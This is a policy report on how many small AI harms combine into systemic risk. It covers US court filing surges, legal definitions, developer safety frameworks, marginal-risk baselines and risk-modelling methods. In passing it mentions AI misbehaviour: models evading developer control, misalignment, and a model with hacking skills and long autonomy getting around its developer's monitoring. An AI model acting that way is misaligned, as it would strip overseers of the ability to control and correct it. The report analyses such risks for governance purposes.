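# Combining many small AI harms into an estimate of systemic risk

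## The problem of many small risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways at once. It can help people forge documents, send an office more applications than it can process, or leave staff out of practice at tasks they once did unaided. The companies, regulators and researchers who assess such harms usually take them one at a time, judge how likely and how bad each one is, and set aside those that look negligible. This produces an estimate for each harm, but not for their combined effect on a bank, hospital or court system that faces many of them in the same period. That effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how the harms relate to one another as well as on how large each one is.

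### Several strains on one court system

In the first half of 2026, for example, the most visible strain on US federal courts was the volume of cases. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had involved people without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share had reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, or 41,490 cases, compared with an earlier average of 23,210 a year. They also ran a detector for AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

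Yet the proportion of cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range, so an administrator who watched only that figure would have missed the extra work within those cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable AI models arrived. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing date that takes up some of the court's time.

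It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Shah and Levy do not claim a causal effect, because everyone gained access to the models at the same time, which left no comparison group. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million filings, finds a rise in self-represented plaintiffs of almost the same size, from 11.33% to 16.94%, but measuring the rise again does not show what caused it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts pointed out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults have risen too, and that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that includes the Great Recession. Economic strain may well explain part of the recent rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the recent count is 79% above its old average and the growth came mostly in disputes where the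 main task is drafting a document, with almost none in patent or securities cases.

A separate body, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), considered the risk of forged evidence. The committee proposes changes to the rules on what federal courts may admit, and in May it discussed whether to write a rule on deepfakes (convincing AI fabrications of images, sound or video). It decided that no amendment was warranted for now. Few courts had faced the problem, and Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that only fifteen of 931 judges surveyed said they had dealt with it. A draft rule was kept in reserve, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* records that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the courts need it. A note to the draft says that jurors who know about deepfakes may stop trusting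 any recording, but it leaves this wider danger to existing rules.

The electronic filing system was also disrupted. In February, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Service Disruption Impacting CM/ECF and PACER* (2026) warned of problems that might affect access for bankruptcy and district courts. In April, the system went down for about three hours in western Michigan, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *SERVICE RESTORED* (2026). Neither notice gives a cause, so nothing connects these outages to AI. They are relevant because they affected the same courts.

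The last strain is more conjectural. Judges and law clerks who rely on AI might lose some skill at checking documents, but the evidence for this comes from medicine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a study of clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months. Their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%.

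Each assessor's judgement is reasonable for the question they had to answer. The committee had to decide whether one rule needed changing, the clerks had to tell lawyers whether they could file that day, and Shah and Levy set out to measure filings. None of them had to estimate how likely the courts are to fall badly behind if more filings, disputes over fakes, outages and weaker checking happen at the same time.

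The same judges would face all of these strains. Precedent requires them to read self-represented complaints generously and overlook technical defects, which takes time, and hearings on suspected fakes would take more. Shah and Levy contrast the courts with the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which shut down temporarily in February 2023 when submissions rose to five times their usual number. Unlike a magazine, which can close for a while or hire more editors, a federal court cannot turn cases away wholesale, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships. The total burden may still be modest, and the steady pace of resolution is some evidence that it is, but estimating it would require looking at all the strains together.

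### Basic terms

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act uses nearly identical words. Combining the two into a single figure can hide important differences between harms. A three-hour outage every month and a thirty-day outage once in twenty years both average 36 hours of downtime a year, though few users would regard them as the same risk.

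In this report, a stressor is anything AI causes or worsens that harms or strains a social or technical system. The flood of machine-drafted complaints, for example, is a stressor on the courts to the extent that AI contributes to it. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working properly, as when a national court system can no longer decide cases soon enough for the decisions to be useful. One judge with an impossible caseload is a harm to only part of that system.

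Two events are statistically dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other; correlation is one measure of dependence. Suppose heavy filings and disputes over fakes each trouble a court in one month out of ten. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in about one month in a hundred, but if the same cheap software drives both, they may coincide in as many as one month in ten. Such coincidences add to the tail, the rare and extreme end of a range of outcomes, such as the worst month a court sees in thirty years. A tail is heavy when extreme outcomes are comparatively likely.

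Response capacity is the staff, money, attention and trust that a society can use to absorb and repair harm. In the courts, the scarcest part of it is judges' time. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working under strain and to recover afterwards. The Michigan court showed some resilience when its filing system was working again the same afternoon. Response capacity can be used up, and a system's resilience depends partly on how much of it remains.

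### Three meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and writers on AI have given it two further meanings that fit poorly with the original and with each other. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the financial usage to work in the 1980s and 1990s on shocks that spread through a market and damage many institutions. One of the most cited definitions, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to its parts. In EU financial law, the term refers to the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In 2008, Steven Schwarcz added a mechanism in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

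The difference between the two definitions matters for small harms. A court system that fails under a dozen unrelated burdens has broken down in Kaufman and Scott's sense, but hardly in Schwarcz's, which requires a single event to start a chain of others.

The AI Act starts from the model instead. Hacker and colleagues divide its definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), into three elements. The risk must be significant for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model into the products that other firms build on it. And it must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if the computation used to train it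 exceeds a set threshold.

The third element excludes the most risks. Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading is that a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models make it markedly greater than older models do, though they would prefer a more open reading. Under the prevailing reading, a danger that old and new models pose equally falls outside the definition, however large it is. Their example is hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Newer models produce fewer of them, so the Act provides at best a narrow basis for treating them as systemic, even if many false statements together erode public trust in information.

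Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in almost the opposite sense to the AI Act. In their glossary, systemic risks arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), likewise referred to broad societal risks from deployment that go beyond what any individual model can do. Both editions warn readers that the AI Act uses the term differently.

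The two differ in which risks they count as systemic. The EU's Code of Practice, which guides model providers in complying with the Act, specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues discuss biological and chemical weapons, hacking and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The systemic risks they list are instead labour market disruption and loss of human autonomy. The Code lets providers identify further risks, including those to fundamental rights, but emphasises the four it specifies.

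Whether the rise in court filings counts as a systemic risk depends on the definition. In the financial sense, it would be systemic only if it threatened the courts' ability to function. Under the AI Act, it probably fails the specificity test, because it began when the best available models were much weaker than today's. It would be the kind of risk Bengio and colleagues describe even if the courts kept functioning, because AI has changed how people behave towards an institution. Kaufman and Scott's definition is the most useful of these for studying many small harms, because it specifies the outcome, breakdown of the whole system, but not how many causes contribute or whether any of them involves an advanced model.

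Hacker and colleagues offer a broader account that considers the scale of the damage, whether it can be undone, whether connections between systems let it spread, and whether there is collective harm beyond the sum of what individuals suffer. They also distinguish four levels at which AI systemic risk can appear.

| Level | How the risk arises | Example from Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many sectors rely on one model, so its faults appear everywhere together | A leading language model's bias distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
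| Multiple models | Separate models with similar data or designs fail in step | Financial firms' models react alike and amplify market swings |
| Model and platform | A large platform amplifies what a model produces | The chatbot Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X |
| Model and institution | Government, finance or law enforcement builds AI into its decisions | Predictive policing carries past bias into the allocation of officers |

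The levels are a good guide to where to look, and they correct the AI Act's excessive focus on the newest models. But most of them start from something a model or platform gets wrong. Much of the strain on the courts comes from software that did what its users asked, for thousands of people who each had a reason to file, and no level describes this well.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and found that researchers rarely attribute systemic risks from AI to a single source and tend to describe them as cumulative rather than sudden. The review records what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible, so it is better evidence of how researchers think about the problem than of how AI harms develop.

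### Four ways small harms combine

"Cumulative" covers several processes, and each calls for different evidence and different arithmetic.

Small harms can combine in four ways. First, they add up. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases of openly available models, each with an acceptable-looking increase in risk, can add up to a substantial one. Second, harms can share a cause, as when many employers and lenders use the same faulty model and it misleads them all in the same week. Third, they can draw on the same capacity, as court filings and forgeries both take up judges' time. This process is the closest of the four to what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, on which lesser AI harms converge until society becomes unstable. Fourth, harms can spread from one part of a system to another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly,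 but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work.

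## How small harms drop out of AI risk assessments

A combined estimate leaves out any harm that has already been screened out. Assessors drop many harms at a screening threshold, a level of probability or severity below which they stop analysing a risk. Legislators write such thresholds into statutes, and AI developers write them into their own safety policies. Comparing each new model with those already on the market creates a less obvious threshold, because a model that is no worse than its rivals may seem to add no risk.

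### Legal definitions

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

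Under the single-incident condition, whether a harm qualifies depends on how it is divided among incidents as well as on its total size. A model acting without oversight could steal $2 billion in 100 thefts of $20 million each without any one theft reaching the threshold, whereas a single theft of $1.1 billion would reach it. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would have more difficulty doing so for thefts that had only the model in common. The words "materially contribute" create a similar gap, because a model could play a minor part in a very large number of harms without contributing materially to any of them. The rise in court filings falls outside the definition because helping someone file a lawful complaint is not on the list of conduct.

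California's legislators had reasons for drawing the line where they did. They said they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and they acknowledged that other models might one day need further legislation. A law with penalties also needs a boundary developers can recognise in advance, and a duty to estimate everything a model might contribute to would be hard to enforce.

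SB 53 is broader on incidents that have already happened. Developers must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that pools the incidents it has reviewed. This would let officials see after the fact if small incidents of that type were accumulating, but developers do not have to estimate the accumulation beforehand.

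New York's RAISE Act began with a similar threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's. Neither state requires developers to add up harms that fall below the threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to determine whether each systemic risk it has identified is acceptable, and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The Code also lists a tendency to compound or cascade among the features that can mark a risk as systemic. Developers that sign must therefore consider risks together, but the Code gives no method for doing so. The requirement also covers only the developer's own model, and only risks that have passed the Code's test for being systemic.

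### What developers choose to track

Company frameworks are narrower than the laws in some respects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the relevant capability closely:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
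- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

The surge in machine-drafted court complaints might well count as net new, since that criterion covers outcomes that were once too expensive to bring about. It clearly fails the severity criterion. It probably fails the last criterion too, because the burden grows over years and Congress could relieve it by creating more judgeships. A slow harm with a feasible remedy fails the last criterion even if nobody ever applies the remedy, so the criterion tends to exclude harms that build up gradually.

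OpenAI also applies the criteria to one area of capability at a time. If two unrelated capabilities could each cause $60 billion of damage, neither would meet the standard for severity, and the framework has no step for considering the combined $120 billion.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now handles these risks through rules on how people may use its products and through investigations of misuse. This change moved persuasion from a process that can block a release to one that operates largely after release.

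OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. It repeats California's single-incident wording and covers the four risks that the Code specifies, most of which have their own set of risk tiers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, for example, a model reaches the second tier when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory.

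To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category and adds safety margins. The margins give some protection when a model is just below a tier in one category. But the framework does not specify what should happen when a model is just below a tier in several categories at once, which may be more worrying than being far below in all of them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also treats risks separately. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", each of which is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels", which set lower thresholds to catch significant risks from weapons, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and AI research by AI, so fewer risks in those areas drop out. A model that reaches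 none of the levels still counts as acceptable, and Google limits the framework's safeguards to what each level requires. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same structure, with a separate threat model, capability assessment and conclusion for CBRN weapons before the part on cybersecurity.

Both companies do recognise some interactions. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around OpenAI's monitoring, and so weaken the company's ability to control every other risk. In Google's view, automating AI research could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Both examples show how one risk could make others worse, but they concern capabilities that the companies already track and leave out what lesser harms might do together.

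Of the three developers, Anthropic goes furthest towards a combined judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, not only the latest. For each threat model, or specific way its models might do harm, the report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not specify how to reach the overall assessment. It could be a sum, a judgement about the worst single threat, or a general impression, and these could give very different answers.

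Anthropic also defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which many small harms might in principle cause. But the thresholds it lists concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This broad definition therefore has limited effect unless the company adds a threat model for accumulated small harms.

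| Framework | Risks covered | How the developer judges acceptability | Provision for combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | By tiers within each category, plus safety margins | No method for combining categories |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Separately for each capability level | Treats AI research as a factor that can worsen other risks |
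| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | By remaining risk for each threat model, weighed against benefits | Overall assessment, by no specified method |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues for a narrow list in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It presents these frameworks as extra scrutiny for harms that could arrive too suddenly for anyone to react, while companies manage other risks under their ordinary policies. Sorting risks by severity also lets a company put its effort where the stakes are highest. These are sound reasons to treat a pandemic weapon differently from a badly drafted lawsuit, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave the lesser harms out of any total, because the suddenness of a harm affects how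 one prepares for it much more than how much damage it eventually does.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A developer can also screen out a risk that is large in absolute terms by showing that its own model adds little to it. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as a world without AI or a world that already contains competitors' models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. They consider the approach sensible in general but are concerned about the choice of baseline.

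A hypothetical series of models shows why the baseline matters. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of disaster was 1% a year before advanced AI, and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points. A developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.2 points.

| Release | Yearly risk after release | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI | Verdict against the previous release | Verdict against the pre-AI world |
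|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | Pass | Pass |
| 2nd | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | Pass | Pass |
| 3rd | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | Pass | Fail |
| 10th | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point | Pass | Fail |
| 20th | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | Pass | Fail |

Every release passes when compared with its predecessor, even though the yearly risk triples. If developers released models twice as often and each one added half as much risk, every release would look safer, but the total would rise just as fast. Real releases would not add risk so evenly, and some might reduce it, for instance by helping defenders find and fix security flaws. But comparing each release only with the one before it doesn't show whether the total risk is rising or falling.

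Alaga and Chen (2025) name the two comparisons in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Their review of developers' policies found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. They do not measure how far total risk has already risen.

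Policies can contain both baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline when deciding which capabilities to track, but it may consider competitors' models when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. SB 53 is firmer about other AI models. It excludes the risk from information only if the public can already find that information in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's output by arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

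By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The references varied in strength. OpenAI had a section on the subject, whereas Amazon only compared its models with "publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models. The idea had spread widely among the largest developers, but these references are not evidence that any of them had weakened a safeguard because of it.

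An example illustrates the companies' justification. Suppose a rival already offers an unguarded model that can help someone build a weapon. A second developer with an equally capable model could spend heavily on safeguards, but the world would be hardly any safer because an attacker would use the rival's model instead. Anthropic also raises a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

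OpenAI attaches conditions to its own version of this argument. It would relax a safeguard only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a comparable system without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions rule out the most careless use of the argument. But the last one requires OpenAI only to stay more protective than the least careful developer, so the minimum standard falls if that developer relaxes its safeguards further.

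Whether the justification holds depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that it holds only if attackers know the riskier model exists, can switch to it easily, and would find two unguarded models no more useful together than one alone. They consider the last condition unlikely because models with different strengths can complement each other. A well-informed attacker choosing between two near-identical products comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone who uses only the best-known chatbot does not.

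The justification is weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of delusions, because these grow with the number of people exposed. If a second company relaxes its safeguards, its users join those already at risk. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of disaster through loss of control, two could roughly double that chance. The strain on the courts is more like the accident case than the weapon case. A second drafting tool adds filings if it reaches people who would not otherwise have sued, but not if it only takes users from the first.

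Companies would also need accurate information about each other, which they may not have. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that cannot be sure whether its own model has crossed a threshold is unlikely to be sure about a competitor's, especially when it cannot see all of the competitor's safeguards.

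Small increases in risk could accumulate even with perfect information. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which several companies each accept a slight increase and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum, whose own members use the method, calls much the same process "risk creep". The forum also says that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it treats the choice of baseline as unresolved.

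European transport regulators also compare risks. Under a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, so each improvement raises the standard for later systems. But when an AI developer uses a competitor's weaker safeguards as its reference, each lapse can lower the standard.

Policies have changed since GovAI's count. Anthropic's current policy requires it to analyse absolute risk for each threat model and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on an argument about marginal risk to go ahead, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve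 the report. Google says it considers the protections on other public models when it judges misuse. For example, if similarly capable models have few safeguards, it says the marginal risk of releasing its own is "likely low".

Anthropic's approach makes the total risk more visible, but the company no longer promises to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about the constraints a company faces is better than keeping commitments it would not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both reactions seem right. Disclosure helps outsiders add up the risk, but someone still needs to be able to act on the result.

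### When is a risk negligible?

All these filters depend on what the assessor counts as one risk. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, which almost any assessor would take seriously, and could happen in 100 different ways, each with a 0.02% chance. An assessor who examines each way separately with a screening threshold of 0.1% will drop all 100 and report no risk. If the same assessor groups them into ten families of 0.2% each, all ten stay in the assessment, though the total danger is the same.

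Small harms can drop out of a risk assessment without anyone being dishonest. SB 53 divides harm by incident, OpenAI divides it by category of capability, and a comparison with the previous model divides it by release. Each division suits some purpose, but if the threshold stays fixed, a careful assessor who divides harm more finely will tend to discard more of it, because more of the pieces fall below the threshold.

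Philosophers call the rule that one may ignore sufficiently small risks the de minimis principle, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that it has no place in a theory of how people ought to make decisions. They consider someone who is certain to die in one of an enormous number of ways, each extremely improbable. If the person applies the principle to each way of dying separately, they will ignore a certain death. If they apply it to the combined probability of death instead, they must find and add up all the small risks before learning which ones they can ignore. People with limited time and information, who need the principle as a shortcut, cannot do this.

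The dilemma is a strong objection to treating a small risk as zero. It is a weaker objection to using a threshold to decide what to study first, because an office can set priorities without assuming that the remaining risks are harmless.

Derek Parfit had made a related point about actions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act that harms nobody perceptibly can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, so it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act on its own. In his best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together, the button presses leave the victims in agony.

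Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy that is closer to the situation of AI developers. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could truthfully say that its own negligence made no difference, because the other four would have caused the disease anyway. Some courts would still hold every company liable. A marginal assessment of each mine would put its contribution at zero, so the five assessments would sum to zero even though the worker dies.

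Parfit's argument is about which acts are wrong, but the asbestos case suggests that it also applies to estimating how much harm will follow, which is the risk assessor's job. When the outcome depends on several contributions at once, assessing a single contribution cannot give the right answer, however accurate the assessment is. The assessor has to consider the contributions together, and must first decide which acts to include. This is easy for the mines, because the worker's employment history lists them, but it may be the hardest part of assessing AI harms spread across many companies and millions of users.

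There is still a good case for thresholds, because analysts' time is limited and a list of every conceivable harm would never end. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. If each of the 100 figures of 0.02% could be wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the total might be anything from 0.2% to 20%, so a single sum would look more precise than it is. An assessor may well learn more by studying the five largest risks properly than by guessing at a hundred tiny ones. These reasons justify leaving small risks out of detailed study but not out of the total, since an assessor can keep an allowance for them without analysing them further.

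Nuclear engineers face the same problem and have a rule for it. Parfit used reactors as an example. If an engineer ignored every one-in-a-million chance of a component failing disastrously on a given day, there would soon be a catastrophe, given enough components and reactors. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how often each would occur. A plant model can generate far more combinations than anyone can use, so engineers discard those below a cut-off frequency.

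A 2009 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, endorsed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires engineers to check this step by repeatedly lowering the cut-off and recalculating the total until it settles. For example, a cut-off is low enough under the standard if making it ten times lower changes the total frequency of core damage by less than 5%. Engineers therefore have to justify the cut-off by its effect on the total, not only by how small each discarded item is.

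The check works well for the disaster with 100 causes. With a cut-off of 0.1% the total is zero, and with a cut-off of 0.01% it jumps to about 2%, so the first cut-off was too high. But the check can fail if the same 2% comes from 20,000 causes of 0.0001% each. Lowering the cut-off from 0.1% to 0.01% would then leave the total at zero, and the assessor might wrongly conclude that lowering it further would make no difference.

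The check would also be harder to use for AI than for reactors. Nuclear engineers know a plant's parts and have records of past failures for many of them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. Still, even rough figures would allow a rough version of the check if assessors recorded what they discarded. Anthropic already commits to publishing its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. If it also listed the risks it had set aside, with an approximate size for each, an outsider could lower the threshold for inclusion and see how much the total changed.

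## Assessing one scenario at a time

Once a risk has passed the screening threshold, assessors usually study it by writing out a scenario, a chain of events leading from a source of harm to its consequences. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick gave this practice a standard form by defining risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In symbols, risk is {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), ...}, where s₁ might be a ransomware attack on a hospital, p₁ its yearly probability and x₁ the damage it would do. Risk is the whole set, so assessing one scenario, however carefully, supplies only one of many triplets.

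### From a source of harm to its consequences

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a complete scenario names the source of harm, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm. Engineers build such chains forward with an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works, or backward with a fault tree, which starts from the final failure and traces the combinations of faults that could produce it.

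Analysts can then estimate a number for each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An attacker has to complete several steps to succeed, so the probability of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each of which experts estimate assuming the earlier ones worked. The invented figures below show the calculation for one kind of ransomware attack.

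| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of entering the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $90 million |

AI raises only two of the six factors, by 50% each, yet the expected damage more than doubles. Assessing one scenario at a time can therefore combine small effects very well, provided they lie on the same path.

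Attackers often have several routes to the same goal, such as tricking an employee or exploiting unpatched software. If two routes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two routes at 10% each, that is 19%. But this formula holds only if the routes are independent. If the firms with careless staff also neglect their software, both routes may work against the same firms, and the true figure could be as low as 10%.

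### What AI practice lacks

Touzet and colleagues reviewed how researchers and companies assess AI risk and found the parts of this method scattered across different work. Published scenarios tended to cover one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and often left out some of the steps between the AI system and the harm. Published estimates mostly measured what a model can do, which is an input to a risk calculation but isn't expressed in units of harm. Many developers were writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A safety case needs only enough evidence to support its conclusion, so it can be persuasive even if it leaves plausible failures unexamined.

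They also found that published attempts at quantification tended to overlook dependence between events. Their example is an AI system that detects phishing emails. A simple model assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed. But attackers learn from their failures and adjust later attempts, so the model understates the chance of an eventual breach.

Murray and colleagues, from the same research group, deal with some of this. For instance, they can represent an attacker's skill as a shared factor that affects several steps. But they treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although they acknowledge that easier crime could attract more criminals. If the improved odds in the table attracted another 25 groups, the expected damage would rise from $90 million to $135 million.

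Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to widen the range of scenarios. Their assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from the dangers people already discuss. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. They look for harm from incompetence as well as from skill, which would include both a chatbot that gives bad legal advice and one that helps write malware.

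The framework includes "propagation operators", which are ways a harm can grow or change as it moves through society. They include accumulation and correlation, which prompt an assessor to consider how small harms might build up or coincide, but the assessor still has to judge how large these effects are. The estimates go into broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. These suit the poor data but make addition awkward, because a dozen risks near the top of one band add up to a risk in the next. A report card then brings together the estimates for all the risks assessed, and this comes closer to a combined result than most other methods do. But it still describes one AI system, whereas the extra work in the courts comes from many people using many different systems.

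### Totals within and across domains

The most detailed numerical results so far concern hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven, the AI systems available in 2025 raised expected yearly damage above a baseline with little or no use of AI. In the other two it fell, which the researchers attribute partly to AI estimators making their uncertainty ranges too narrow.

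Those estimators were language models playing the part of security experts. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and their estimates of the increase were much higher, in places more than ten times as high. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also give no total for cyber risk. They say they had to narrow each scenario to make it possible to estimate, and that covering more of the field would take many more risk models.

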